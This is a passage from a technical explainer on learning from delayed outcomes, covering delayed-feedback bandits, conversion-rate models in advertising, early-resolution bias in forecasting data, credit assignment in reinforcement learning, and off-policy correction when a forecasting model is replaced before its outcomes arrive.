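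The delay does little to prevent learning. Joulani and colleagues give a guarantee for a version of UCB that updates on late outcomes. Over a century of ten forecasts a day, it would publish the accurate 0.4 at most about 64,000 times on average if outcomes were immediate. A year's delay raises that limit by at most 3,650. Collecting enough outcomes to tell the two scores apart takes much longer than waiting for any one outcome, because the gap between the scores is small compared with the randomness of individual defaults.

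That guarantee assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Here defaults are known sooner, and a higher forecast causes more of them, so the delay depends on both the outcome and the forecast. The proof of the bound for adversarial outcomes would fail too, because forecasts that changed the delays would also change which copy handled which question. But the method that fills in best and worst cases works for any link between outcome and delay, as long as the odds for each arm stay fixed. With a gap of 0.04, it needs 99% of the outcomes, which here means waiting the full year. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also mentions an algorithm for unlabelled adversarial outcomes that allows delays to depend on the learner's past actions. It still learns, but more slowly, with regret that grows like n^(2/3).

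A forecast's influence on later questions is harder to account for. Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best fixed arm on the questions that actually came. For the institute, this means imagining that it had published different forecasts while lenders still reacted to the real ones. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this could never happen. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's results with what it would have got by following another policy from the start, with the world reacting to that policy.

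Ordinary regret and policy regret can give completely different results. Suppose one first move ruins every later round, whatever the learner does next. A learner that makes this move has no ordinary regret, because no other choice would have done better in any of the ruined rounds, but its policy regret grows with every round.

Arora and colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if rewards may depend on all of the learner's past moves. If each reward depends only on the current move and the m before it, the learner can repeat each choice for a batch of more than m rounds and learn from the batch's average reward. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect the previous choice. With this method, an algorithm whose ordinary regret over n rounds grows like √n has policy regret that grows like n^(2/3).

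If lenders remembered the institute's forecasts for a year, m would be 3,650, and the institute would have to keep to one way of forecasting for more than a year at a time. The theorem assumes immediate outcomes, so the resolution delay would add to that time. A learner that varied its forecasts from one firm to the next could still discover that low forecasts score better on their own questions. It would be much less likely to discover the effects of its forecasts on later years, because each year's defaults would follow a mixture of high and low forecasts.

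## What happens to predictions whose outcomes are still unknown?

For the bandit learners above, missing outcomes were marked as missing. Many commercial systems record them as a "no" instead, and researchers have studied the consequences most closely in online advertising. Advertisers often pay only when someone who clicks on an advert later buys something or takes another agreed step, which the industry calls a conversion. The company placing the adverts therefore predicts each person's chance of buying and uses it to decide how much to bid for the space. But a purchase can come weeks after the click, and if the company retrains its model in the meantime, the data won't distinguish people who will buy later from people who never will.

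*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) measured the time from click to purchase in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, which tracked clicks for 30 days. About 30% of purchases came within an hour of the click, but half came after more than a day and 13% after more than two weeks.

Suppose 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase and buyers wait ten days on average. Out of 1,000 clicks, 100 will lead to a purchase, but only about 50 of those purchases will happen in the first seven days. A model trained on day seven would learn a purchase rate of about 5%, because the training data would label the other 50 clicks as non-purchases. Those 50 clicks are false negatives, since they will lead to purchases later.

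### A chance of buying and a waiting time

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) splits the problem into two unknowns, the chance *p* that a click ever leads to a purchase and the wait *d* if it does. Chapelle assumed that waits follow an exponential distribution, which means that a future buyer's chance of buying in the next hour doesn't depend on how long they have already waited. The chance that a future buyer still hasn't bought after *a* days is e^(−λ*a*), where λ is one divided by the average wait in days.

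A click that led to a purchase after d days has the likelihood

p × λe^(−λd).

A click that has not led to a purchase after a days has the likelihood

(1 − p) + p × e^(−λa).

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy but haven't yet. Training that ignores the delay uses only the first term. The second term is large for a recent click and shrinks as the click ages, so an old click without a purchase counts as a real "no", while a new one has little effect on the model. Fitting the model means finding the values of p and λ that make the dataset most likely. In practice, both depend on the person and the advert.

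In the example, λ is 0.1 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. The chance that a click has led to a purchase within seven days is 0.1 × (1 − 0.497), or about 5.0%. The chance that it hasn't is 95.0%, which includes 4.97% for purchases still to come. The chance that a click without a purchase by day seven will lead to one later is therefore 4.97/94.97, or about 5.2%. If there is still no purchase by day 30, the chance is about 0.6%.

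One way to fit the model is to count each open click as a fraction of a buyer and repeat the calculation until the estimate stops changing. If the calculation starts from the mistaken rate of 5% and takes the ten-day average wait as known, each of the 950 open clicks has a 2.5% chance of a later purchase. That adds about 24 expected buyers to the 50 known ones and raises the estimate to about 7.5%. The next round gives 8.7%, and the estimate eventually reaches 10%.

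The model uses the dates of the clicks to distinguish slow buyers from few buyers. If only 5% of people ever bought and they all bought immediately, 5% of seven-day-old clicks would have led to a purchase, just as in the example. But the figure for fourteen-day-old clicks would also be 5%, whereas with a ten-day average wait it is 7.5%.

*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) lists the model's assumptions, including that the chance of a purchase doesn't change over time and that nearly all purchases fall within a fixed window. It also notes that the model is slow to fit. Yasui and colleagues needed about 140 hours to train it on seven slices of the Criteo data.

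The exponential shape fits real waits poorly. If 30% of buyers bought in the first hour and the rest kept buying at that rate, more than 99.9% would have bought within a day, but in the Criteo data only about half had. Letting λ differ between clicks helps, but it can't reproduce the daily rhythm in the data, which comes from people shopping at particular times of day.

Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, let the distribution of waiting times take any shape. They model the hazard, which is the rate at which people who will eventually buy, but haven't yet, do so at a given moment. The hazard is a sum of overlapping bumps along the time axis, and the height of each bump depends on the features of the person and the advert. The chance that an eventual buyer is still waiting after *a* days is e^(−H), where H is the area under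 the hazard up to day *a*. This term replaces e^(−λa) in the likelihood. If the hazard is constant, the model reduces to Chapelle's. On real advertising data, the flexible version predicted purchases better than Chapelle's model.

### Giving early purchases more weight

Yasui and colleagues correct the training data instead of modelling the wait and the purchase together. They give each record an importance weight, which is the true chance of its label divided by the chance of seeing that label so early. In the example, only 50.3% of purchases are visible by day seven, so each counts as 1/0.503, or about 1.99 purchases. Each open click counts as 0.948 of a non-buyer, because 94.8% of open clicks will never lead to a purchase. The weighted totals are 100 buyers and 900 non-buyers, which match the true counts.

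The researchers estimate the weights by going back to an earlier cutoff, labeling the clicks as they stood then, and checking which apparent non-buyers bought afterwards. They compared methods on the Criteo data by log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what happened. Ordinary training scored 0.4076, Chapelle's model 0.3989 and the weighted model 0.3928. The weighted model trained in about two hours.

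They then ran a 14-day live test covering about a million advert displays, picking the weighted or the unweighted model at random for each bid. The weighted model brought in 31% more purchases and spent 28% more. Its cost per purchase was 2% lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The unweighted model had been underestimating everyone's likelihood of buying and losing auctions worth winning. The weighting corrected this but didn't clearly find better customers.

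People also differ in how quickly they buy. In *Dual Learning Algorithm for Delayed Conversions*, Saito, Morishita and Yasui (2020) note that decisive people tend to buy soon after clicking, so early purchases overrepresent them. For each person, their method estimates the chance that a purchase would be visible by now and weights the purchase accordingly. This removes the bias if the recorded features capture everything that affects both the purchase and the wait.

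The drawback is higher variance. By their formula, the variance of the training loss in the example is about twice as high on day seven as it would be with complete data, and almost twelve times as high after one day, when fewer than 10% of purchases have arrived and each counts as more than ten. They reduce the variance by accepting some bias. In their simulations, Chapelle's model did better when waits were exponential, and theirs did better when waits followed another distribution and the training period was two days or less.

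### Fresh data or complete data

The simplest remedy is to wait before labelling a click as a non-purchase. *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports that 60% of Criteo purchases arrive within a day, 80% within a week and 90% within two weeks, though its count differs slightly from that of Yasui and colleagues. A two-week wait therefore gets most labels right, but it means the newest click in the training data is two weeks old. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off between complete labels and recent ones. Products and campaigns change during the wait, and Yasui and colleagues cite a figure of 11.3% for the share of traffic that comes from new campaigns.

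*Follow the Prophet* compared several corrections in a simulation of hourly updates, and only its own method did better than waiting for the best fixed period. Importance weighting did poorly, but it was not designed for continuous updating. The paper's method separately predicts purchases within 1, 7, 14, 21 and 30 days, and trains each prediction on clicks old enough for that outcome to be known. It then learns to combine the five predictions by imitating a model trained on older clicks with complete labels.

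Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, divide the window into consecutive stretches instead. For each stretch, the model predicts the chance of a purchase among people who haven't already bought, and it can learn about the first stretch long before the last one ends. The chance of ever buying is one minus the product of the chances of not buying in each stretch. In the example, people have a 5.0% chance of buying in the first week and, if they don't buy then, a 5.2% chance of buying later, so their chance of ever buying is 1 − 0.950 × 0.948, or about 10%.

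Other systems train on each click early and correct the record later. In the simplest version, every click enters at once as a non-purchase, and a second copy enters as a purchase if the person buys. With 1,000 clicks and 100 buyers, the model trains on 1,100 records and learns a rate of 9.1%, which is easy to convert back to 10%. But buyers appear twice and everyone else once, so the data also misrepresent what kinds of people click. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) fixed this in *Real Negatives Matter* by also entering the real non-buyers a second time, once their window had closed. They deployed the method in Alibaba's advertising system and reported that the purchase rate rose by more than 6% in several settings.

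*TWICE*, from the video company Kuaishou, separates the two kinds of evidence. Recent clicks train the chance of a purchase, and late purchases train only the model of waiting times. The link between them is

purchase rate so far = final purchase rate × share of purchases that have arrived,

which in the example is 5.0% = 10% × 50.3%. The waiting times need a correction of their own. If clicks doubled this week, more of today's purchases will come from recent clicks, and waits will look shorter than they are. The system allows for this by keeping track of how many purchases it expected from each earlier period. In a live test in Kuaishou's Kwai app, it raised revenue by 1.9% and purchases by 2.1%, and the company then switched all its traffic to it.

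### Correcting a model after it has been trained

When a late purchase arrives, the company could correct the label and retrain from scratch, but that is expensive. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, estimate what retraining would have done and adjust the model directly. An influence function is a formula for how a model's parameters would shift if one training example changed. For a set of corrected labels, the shift is roughly

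H⁻¹ × (1/n) × Σ(g_wrong − g_right),

where n is the number of training examples and g is the slope of the training loss for one click, first with the wrong label and then with the right one. H is the curvature of the loss over all the data, which measures how firmly the other examples hold the parameters in place.

The formula works best for small changes. For a one-parameter logistic model that has learned the mistaken 5% rate from 1,000 clicks, using the formula to correct ten labels moves the estimate to 6.1%, while retraining would give 6.0%. Correcting all 50 at once moves it to 13%, instead of the 10% from retraining.

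Ding and colleagues tested the method on Criteo data, with ten days between the end of training and the test:

| Method | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.4187 |
| Chapelle's model | 0.4152 |
| Importance weighting | 0.4020 |
| Influence functions | 0.3958 |
| Full retraining | 0.3930 |

The update took 14.8 seconds, compared with 1,351 seconds for the original training. Part of its advantage comes from using the purchases that arrived during the ten days, which Chapelle's model and the weights had to estimate. It does not account for purchases that are still to come. The older methods also performed worse as time passed. With a 14-day gap, Chapelle's model was slightly worse than no correction at ranking buyers above non-buyers, although its log loss was still better.

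### Forecasting questions that resolve early

An advertising database contains every click, whether or not a purchase followed, but forecasting datasets often contain only resolved questions, which causes an error in the opposite direction.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within a year, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. This share is realistic. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the share of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions that resolve "yes" at about 30%. After three months, seven or eight questions have resolved, all of them "yes". A model trained on these alone would learn that such events always happen.

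Real datasets mix old and new questions, so the bias is smaller. Suppose the institute has issued a batch of 100 such questions every three months. Four batches have run their full year, and the other three are nine, six and three months old. The finished batches contain 120 "yes" and 280 "no", so 30% resolved "yes". In the newer batches, 45 questions have already resolved "yes" and the rest are still open. Among all resolved questions, "yes" makes up 165 of 445, or 37%. If the institute counted open questions as "no", the share would be 165 of 700, or 24%.

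*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) documents the bias in a simulation and in real data. In the simulation of 100,000 events, a forecaster who knew every probability exactly appeared to forecast too low until all the scheduled dates had passed. The real data were 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 of the questions had a scheduled date after the day of data collection, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" for given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. A model trained on such data will learn to forecast too high.

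The solution is to leave out every question whose scheduled date is still in the future, as Turtel and colleagues did for their test set and Metaculus does in its public track record. This can mean a very long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, and nobody can score them fairly until 2038. Lehmann prefers to ask for a probability for each year, so that part of the forecast can be scored every year.

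The direction of the bias depends on the wording of the question. "Will the firm survive the year?" can resolve early only as "no".

Advertising systems can also make the forecasters' mistake. *MTL-MHOL* treats a purchase as final as soon as it happens, but a non-purchase as final only when its stretch of the window has ended. As described, this rule adds recent buyers to the training data before equally recent non-buyers. The paper reports well-calibrated predictions, so the effect may have been small.

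People who make forecasts may also respond to early resolution. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a forecaster who gets a reward when the question resolves and prefers to have it sooner. Let p be the chance that the event happens, q the chance that it happens early, and r the extra value of an early reward. Under the Brier score, the best forecast to report is

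(p + qr)/(1 + qr).

If p is 30%, q is 20% and an early reward is worth 50% more, the forecaster does best by saying 36%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in tournament data from Metaculus that forecasters raise their forecasts in this way. A training process can produce the same distortion without any preference for early rewards, if it uses early outcomes in more updates than late ones. Questions that resolve early make forecasts look too low, so a dataset that includes them can partly hide the exaggeration.

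### When a forecast changes the timing

All these corrections assume that forecasts don't affect when events happen, but a published forecast can bring an event forward or delay it. In the default example, a higher interest rate may make a firm that would have failed within the year anyway run out of money sooner.

Return to the seven batches of questions, and suppose that publishing the forecasts affects when the events happen but not how many do. In every case the true frequency is 30%:

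| When the events happen | "Yes" among resolved questions | "Yes" if open questions count as "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the year | 37% | 24% |
| All in the first six months | 41% | 28% |
| All in the last six months | 33% | 19% |

A model retrained on either kind of record would treat events hastened by forecasts as more frequent, and so would forecast higher probabilities for them. If higher forecasts hasten events further, the next dataset would be even more lopsided. This can happen in ordinary supervised training, even if the model gets no credit for influencing events, because the forecasts change which records it is trained on.

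Correcting for the delay could make the estimate worse. A correction fitted to the old, even pace would treat the events from the first three months as a quarter of the year's total. If forecasts hastened the events so that 15 arrived by then, it would predict 60 for the year, twice the true number. To avoid this, the developers could add the published forecast to the waiting-time model's inputs, so that the model could fit different paces for high and low forecasts. Or they could wait until every scheduled date had passed, when the count would be 30 regardless of timing.

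Waiting doesn't help if a prediction prevents its own outcome from ever being recorded, as when a lender rejects an applicant who is predicted to default. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on approved applicants can push a model's parameters as far from their correct values as the allowed range permits, even when its predictions don't influence repayment. In their example, every applicant would repay, but the model rejects everyone in a group that makes up nine in ten applicants. The model has a single parameter, and changing it raises one group's predicted chance of repaying while lowering the other's. Each repaid loan moves the parameter further in the direction that favors the approved group, so the rejected group's predicted chance of repaying keeps falling.

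Their remedy resembles the method of Lancewicki and colleagues, who filled in best and worst cases for missing rewards. For each rejected applicant, the lender assumes a range for the chance of repayment and trains the model to minimize a pessimistic estimate of the loss within that range. In a simulation of lending, the model performed almost as well as one trained with every applicant's outcome. The guarantee gets weaker as the range gets wider, and a lender may have little basis for choosing a narrow range if it has never approved anyone like the applicant.

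## How does reinforcement learning trace a late reward to an earlier choice?

A bandit learner gets a separate reward for each choice. In most reinforcement learning tasks, a program called the agent makes many choices before a single reward arrives, as in a chess game won or lost after forty moves. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1961 that each success follows a vast number of decisions, and that the agent has to work out which of them deserve the credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines this credit assignment problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from limited experience.

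### Returns, discounts and values

The return is the total reward from a given moment until the task ends. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) for every step the agent has to wait:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, a reward one month away counts for 74% of its size, and a reward one year away for about 2.6%. An agent would then prefer a reward of 0.03 today to a reward of 1 in a year. Setting γ to 1 removes the discount.

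Forecasting rewards arrive after different delays, so discounting can change which forecast scores best. If the delays were equal, discounting would shrink every reward by the same factor and leave the best choice unchanged. Suppose a firm has a 40% chance of default, whatever forecast the institute publishes, and that a default is recorded after 284 days and a survival after 365. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the penalty after a default counts 2.26 times as much as the penalty after a survival, and the forecast with the best expected discounted Brier score is about 60%. Hoga and Lehmann's formula for human forecasters who prefer early rewards gives the same answer.

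A value function estimates the expected return from a given state, or situation. An action value estimates the expected return from taking a particular action in that state. The action's advantage is its action value minus the state's value, and many methods train an agent by making actions with positive advantages more likely. Knowing every action's advantage would solve the credit assignment problem, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate advantages.

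### Three ways to pass a reward back

Full-return methods, or Monte Carlo methods, wait until the task ends and credit each choice with all the reward that came after it. The estimates are right on average, but they are noisy because each choice also gets credit for unrelated rewards that came later. Suppose a good first choice adds 1 to the return, and each of the next 100 steps adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent would have to try each option about 800 times before the difference between their average returns was twice its standard error. With ten noisy steps, it would need about 80 tries of each. A long delay adds no noise if nothing else affects the reward during it.

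Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step, it compares its estimate for the current state with the reward it just received plus its estimate for the next state:

V(now) ← V(now) + α[r + γV(next) − V(now)],

where V is the estimated value and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. This reduces the noise, because the estimate for the next state averages over many earlier runs. But the reward travels back slowly. Take a ten-step task with a reward of 1 at the end, no discount, a learning rate of 0.1 and estimates that all start at zero. The first run raises only the last state's estimate, to 0.1. The second run raises the one before it to 0.01. The first state's estimate doesn't move until the tenth run, and then by one ten-billionth. Later updates are much larger, and the estimate gets halfway to its true value after about 100 runs. Until then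 it is biased towards its starting value.

This example follows the same path every time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) argue in *RUDDER* that when paths vary, the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay. They also show a similar problem with full returns, where the number of earlier estimates that a noisy late reward disturbs grows exponentially with the delay at first, and then linearly.

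Eligibility traces let TD learning credit many earlier choices at once. Each choice gets a marker that starts at 1 and is multiplied by γλ at every step, where γ is the discount factor and λ (lambda) is a decay setting between 0 and 1. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the agent updates every earlier choice in proportion to its marker's current value. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary TD learning, while values near 1 make the updates more like learning from full returns, with less bias and more noise. With λ at 0.9 and no discounting (γ = 1), the marker falls to 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty.

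Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, object that traces measure relevance only by time, so the most recent choice always gets the most credit. If each step were one day, the trace of a forecast published in March would have almost disappeared by the time the lender recorded a default in December, however much the forecast had contributed.

### Redistributing the reward

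Three methods designed for long delays appeared between 2018 and 2020. The first, RUDDER, assigns credit by training a neural network with a memory for sequences on completed runs to predict the final return after each step. It then uses the change in the prediction at each step as that step's reward.

For example, success might give a reward of 1, and the network might predict a 0.5 chance of success at the start. A routine choice that leaves the prediction at 0.5 receives no reward. If the next choice raises the prediction to 0.8, it receives 0.3. When the task succeeds, the method adds the missing 0.2 at the end so that the total still matches the real return. Because the totals match, the best way to behave stays the same even if the network's predictions are poor. Good predictions make learning faster because most of the reward arrives right after the choice that earned it.

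Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the method on artificial tasks in which an early choice affects a reward at the end. For one of these tasks, they give the average number of runs each method needed:

| Delay in steps | Full returns | TD with eligibility traces | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,921 | 66,141 | 3,520 |
| 20 | 22,911 | 171,572 | 3,814 |
| 35 | 50,464 | 383,422 | 3,850 |

RUDDER's learning time barely changed as the delay grew. The table gives less support to the claim about exponential growth, since learning with traces took only 5.8 times as long when the delay was 3.5 times as long.

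Results on 52 Atari video games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to a standard method raised the final score in 29 games and lowered it in 23. In Bowling, where the points come only at the end, the score rose from 56 to 192. In Hero it fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which the researchers attribute to false rewards from the network's prediction errors. RUDDER needs completed runs with different returns, and a network that can identify from the sequence what made the returns differ. Very long sequences remain a problem. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a later method that uses no such network and gives every step an equal share of the return.

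### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment starts from what happened and works out which choices made it more likely. It compares how often the agent makes a choice in general with how often it turns out to have made that choice when a particular outcome follows:

credit ratio = P(choice | outcome) / P(choice) = P(outcome | choice) / P(outcome).

If the institute publishes a forecast of 0.4 for a random half of a set of similar firms and 0.2 for the rest, a stable signal of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.5 mean that 40% of the first group and 30% of the second will default. Among the firms that default, 57% will have had the forecast of 0.4, compared with 50% of all firms. The ratio of these two percentages is 1.14, regardless of how long the firms take to default. A forecast of 0.4 therefore makes default 14% more likely than the institute's usual mixture of forecasts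 does. If lenders ignored the forecasts, the ratio would be 1 and neither forecast would get any credit.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the hindsight method on small diagnostic tasks, averaging 100 runs of each. In one task, the first choice leads to either a reward or a penalty at the end, but the states in between look identical and give random rewards with a standard deviation of 2. TD learning failed even without the noise because it couldn't distinguish the two paths. Learning from full returns worked, but performance got worse as the noise increased. The version of the hindsight method that assigns credit based on the final state handled noise best. The version based on the total return did about as well as full returns, because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise.

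The method needs an accurate model of which choice the agent probably made, given the starting state and the outcome. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) lists how to learn this model from limited data as one of the open questions. The starting state must also include everything that guided the choice. For example, if the institute published 0.4 for firms it privately knew to be weak, the ratio would be above 1 even if no lender read the forecast.

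### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who plays a poor game of football but wins because a teammate she has just met turns out to be excellent. A full-return method would reinforce all of Alice's mistakes. Subtracting the expected result wouldn't help, because nobody knew beforehand how good the teammate was.

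Their solution is to calculate the expected result afterwards, using information learned since the choice. If the teammate turns out to be skilled, a win was likely anyway, and Alice's play earns little credit. They proved that this keeps the estimate right on average and never makes it noisier, as long as the extra information is independent of the choice. If the information reveals the choice, the expected result can already include the choice's own effect, so the choice gets too little credit. In the extreme case, the agent attributes every result to luck and learns nothing.

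The institute could legitimately use a rise in the central bank's interest rate as extra information, because a forecast about one firm didn't cause it. The rate charged by the firm's own lender wouldn't qualify, because the lender set it after reading the forecast.

In the main experiment, an agent could pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in a second, and use the key to open a door in a third for a reward of 1. Each apple was worth either 1 or 10, at random, which made it hard to see the value of the key. A standard method needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. The counterfactual method learned to open it quickly and consistently. It also outperformed hindsight credit assignment, which did badly even when the apples had a fixed value.

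Another experiment resembles forecasting when many predictions are still unresolved. The agent made choices in up to six tasks, and the results arrived later, in mixed order. The counterfactual method solved all the tasks within 500 million steps, while the standard method had learned only the ones with large rewards after two billion steps.

The method needs no model of the world, but it must find information that predicts the return without revealing the choice. It learns to do this by training a second network to guess the choice from the information, then removing whatever helped the guess. The removal is imperfect, and in a simple test where chance played almost no part, the method did worse than a standard one because it still attributed part of the result to chance.

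### What language-model agents have kept

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. A model solving a hard mathematics problem may write 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before its answer is marked right or wrong. An agent that fixes software may take 100 turns and produce half a million tokens.

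The usual starting point is GRPO, the group comparison that *FutureWorld* uses. It is simpler than any of the methods above, since it has no learned value function and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. It is a full-return method with the group's average as its baseline. Zhang reports that it works reasonably well for single answers but poorly for long tasks, where one wrong turn causes dozens of good turns to receive the same penalty.

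Researchers have therefore brought back most of the older ideas. A method called AgentPRM estimates the value of each turn by TD learning, because full returns would require rerunning the environment many times. It reportedly needs about an eighth as much data. Several methods redistribute the final reward across steps, as RUDDER does. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), which covers agents on long tasks, lists a new method based on selective eligibility traces.

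The main change is that the language model itself often replaces the specially trained networks. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the model the successful outcome and measure the probability it then assigns to each action it took. Actions with high scores get extra credit on top of GRPO's. With a seven-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Spreading the credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%, so closeness in time was still useful.

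These gains don't show that the credit went to the right actions. The original method divides an action's probability in hindsight by its probability beforehand. Tan and colleagues instead divide by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the run, which can reverse the ranking. If a routine action has a probability of 0.9 both beforehand and in hindsight, and a decisive one rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the original ratios are 1 and 2.5. In a run with only these two actions, the new ratios are about 1.3 and 0.7.

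*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer method that combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step. The balance between the two depends on how improbable the model's response was under the model itself. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on the same two benchmarks.

Researchers can't tell from an attempt's success alone whether a given step caused the success or was merely lucky. A counterfactual method called C3 replaces a single turn with a default and has a language model estimate how the rest of the attempt would have gone. Zhang warns that such estimates reflect only the model's predictions unless researchers check them by restarting the task from the same point.

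### Accuracy needs only a question number

A forecasting system can do without most of these methods because its records link each forecast to its outcome by question number. Each reward therefore belongs to a single, known forecast. Discounting the reward for delay would not help and, as the 40% example showed, could teach the model to report 60%.

Tracing the reward within an attempt is still useful because it shows which searches or reasoning steps helped. CriticSearch, a method in Zhang's survey, has a second language model read the whole attempt alongside the correct answer and rate each search. A longer wait for the outcome doesn't make this harder, because the attempt is over before the wait begins.

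If developers reward a model for its total score over a year of questions, a forecast made in March would share the credit for every score that followed, including scores on outcomes it had influenced. Discounting would reduce that credit without removing it. Rewarding each forecast only for its own outcome would exclude its effects on other questions, but would still include its effect on the outcome it predicted.

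### Influence needs a second forecast

Measuring how much of an outcome a forecast caused requires a comparison with what would have happened under a different forecast, which a question number can't provide. According to Zhang, such a comparison is valid when researchers restore the same starting state, try each action under the same conditions, and average the difference in results. Researchers can do this in a game or a simulator, but they can't rerun a year of lending.

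Without a rerun, the institute may be unable to tell from its records even whether high forecasts cause defaults or prevent them. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that also applies to the institute. Suppose half of a group of firms have a hidden weakness, the institute publishes high forecasts for exactly those firms and low forecasts for the others, and every firm defaults. The same records fit two explanations. Perhaps the weak firms would have survived with low forecasts, in which case high forecasts cause defaults. Or perhaps the other firms would have survived with high forecasts, because those would have prompted a rescue.

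A model in training can avoid this problem because reinforcement learning samples its outputs partly at random. Publishing 0.3 for some firms and 0.4 for similar ones then works like a randomized experiment. If the institute scores each forecast against its own firm's outcome, the model also gets credit for the forecast's influence on that outcome.

Scoring several attempts against one outcome removes most of the credit a forecast gets for making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the same firm and the institute publishes only one of them. If it publishes 0.4, the true chance of default is 0.4, and an attempt f has an average penalty of (f − 0.4)² + 0.24. If it publishes 0.2, the true chance is 0.3 and the average penalty is (f − 0.3)² + 0.21. Publishing the lower forecast reduces the second term by 0.03 for all four attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's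 average score, which cancels this shared improvement and leaves the squared term to favour the attempts closest to the true chance. Subtracting a value function's estimate instead would leave the 0.03 in, because it estimates the expected score before the model has chosen a forecast.

Counterfactual credit assignment explains why the effect of subtracting a group's average score depends on whether anyone acts on the forecast. The average depends on the outcome, so subtracting it uses information from after the choice. If nobody acts on the forecast, the outcome is independent of the choice and the subtraction removes only luck. When lenders do act on it, the outcome depends on the choice, so the subtraction also removes credit for the forecast's influence on the outcome.

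It removes almost all of it. Publishing an attempt moves the true chance towards that attempt and away from the other three, which improves its score relative to theirs. But with a linear response like the one in the default example, an attempt above the group's average gains as much from this as one equally far below. The effect can make the model's forecasts more spread out, but it doesn't favour low forecasts over high ones.

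## What happens when the model is replaced before the outcome arrives?

If the institute waits a year for each outcome and releases a new model every two months, it will have replaced the model that made a forecast six times by the time the outcome arrives. Only the newest version can still learn from that outcome, and what it learns depends on the training method.

In supervised retraining, the institute runs the newest model on the old question and adjusts the model so that its answer moves closer to the recorded outcome. This calculation doesn't use the forecast that the earlier version published. Any later model can use the same accounts and outcome, so replacing a model wastes no data. The data are still old, however, and *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) notes that when labels arrive d steps late, a model trained on them is at least d steps behind the present.

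Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO, also update the newest version of the model, but the reward measures how well an earlier version's answer did. The newest version might rarely give that answer.

### Weighting old answers

The usual correction is to weight the reward for each old answer by the importance ratio, the probability that the current model gives that answer divided by the probability that the old model gave it. Suppose that, for a certain kind of firm, the old model had a 0.20 probability of forecasting a 40% chance of default, and the current model has a 0.02 probability of giving the same forecast. The ratio is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. Out of 1,000 such firms, the old model gave that forecast for about 200, while the current one would give it for about 20. Each of the 200 therefore counts as a tenth of a case, so that the average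 reward matches what the current model would earn.

The ratio corrects for how often a model gives an answer, but not for changes in how people respond to that answer. If lenders paid more attention to the institute's forecasts last year than they do now, the old reward reflects more influence than the same forecast would have today. If lenders haven't changed, the current model receives any credit for influence along with the credit for accuracy.

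*FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, stores each attempt with the probability the old model gave it. Recalculating that probability later may give a different number, because text generation and training can use different software. A forecasting system would have to keep these probabilities for a year.

Large ratios cause more trouble than small ones. An answer whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.20 gets a weight of 10, so one lucky result counts ten times. Long answers make this worse, because the ratio for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios for its tokens. For a 1,000-token answer, the ratio is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, if the current model is 1% less likely to write each token, and about 21,000 if it is 1% more likely.

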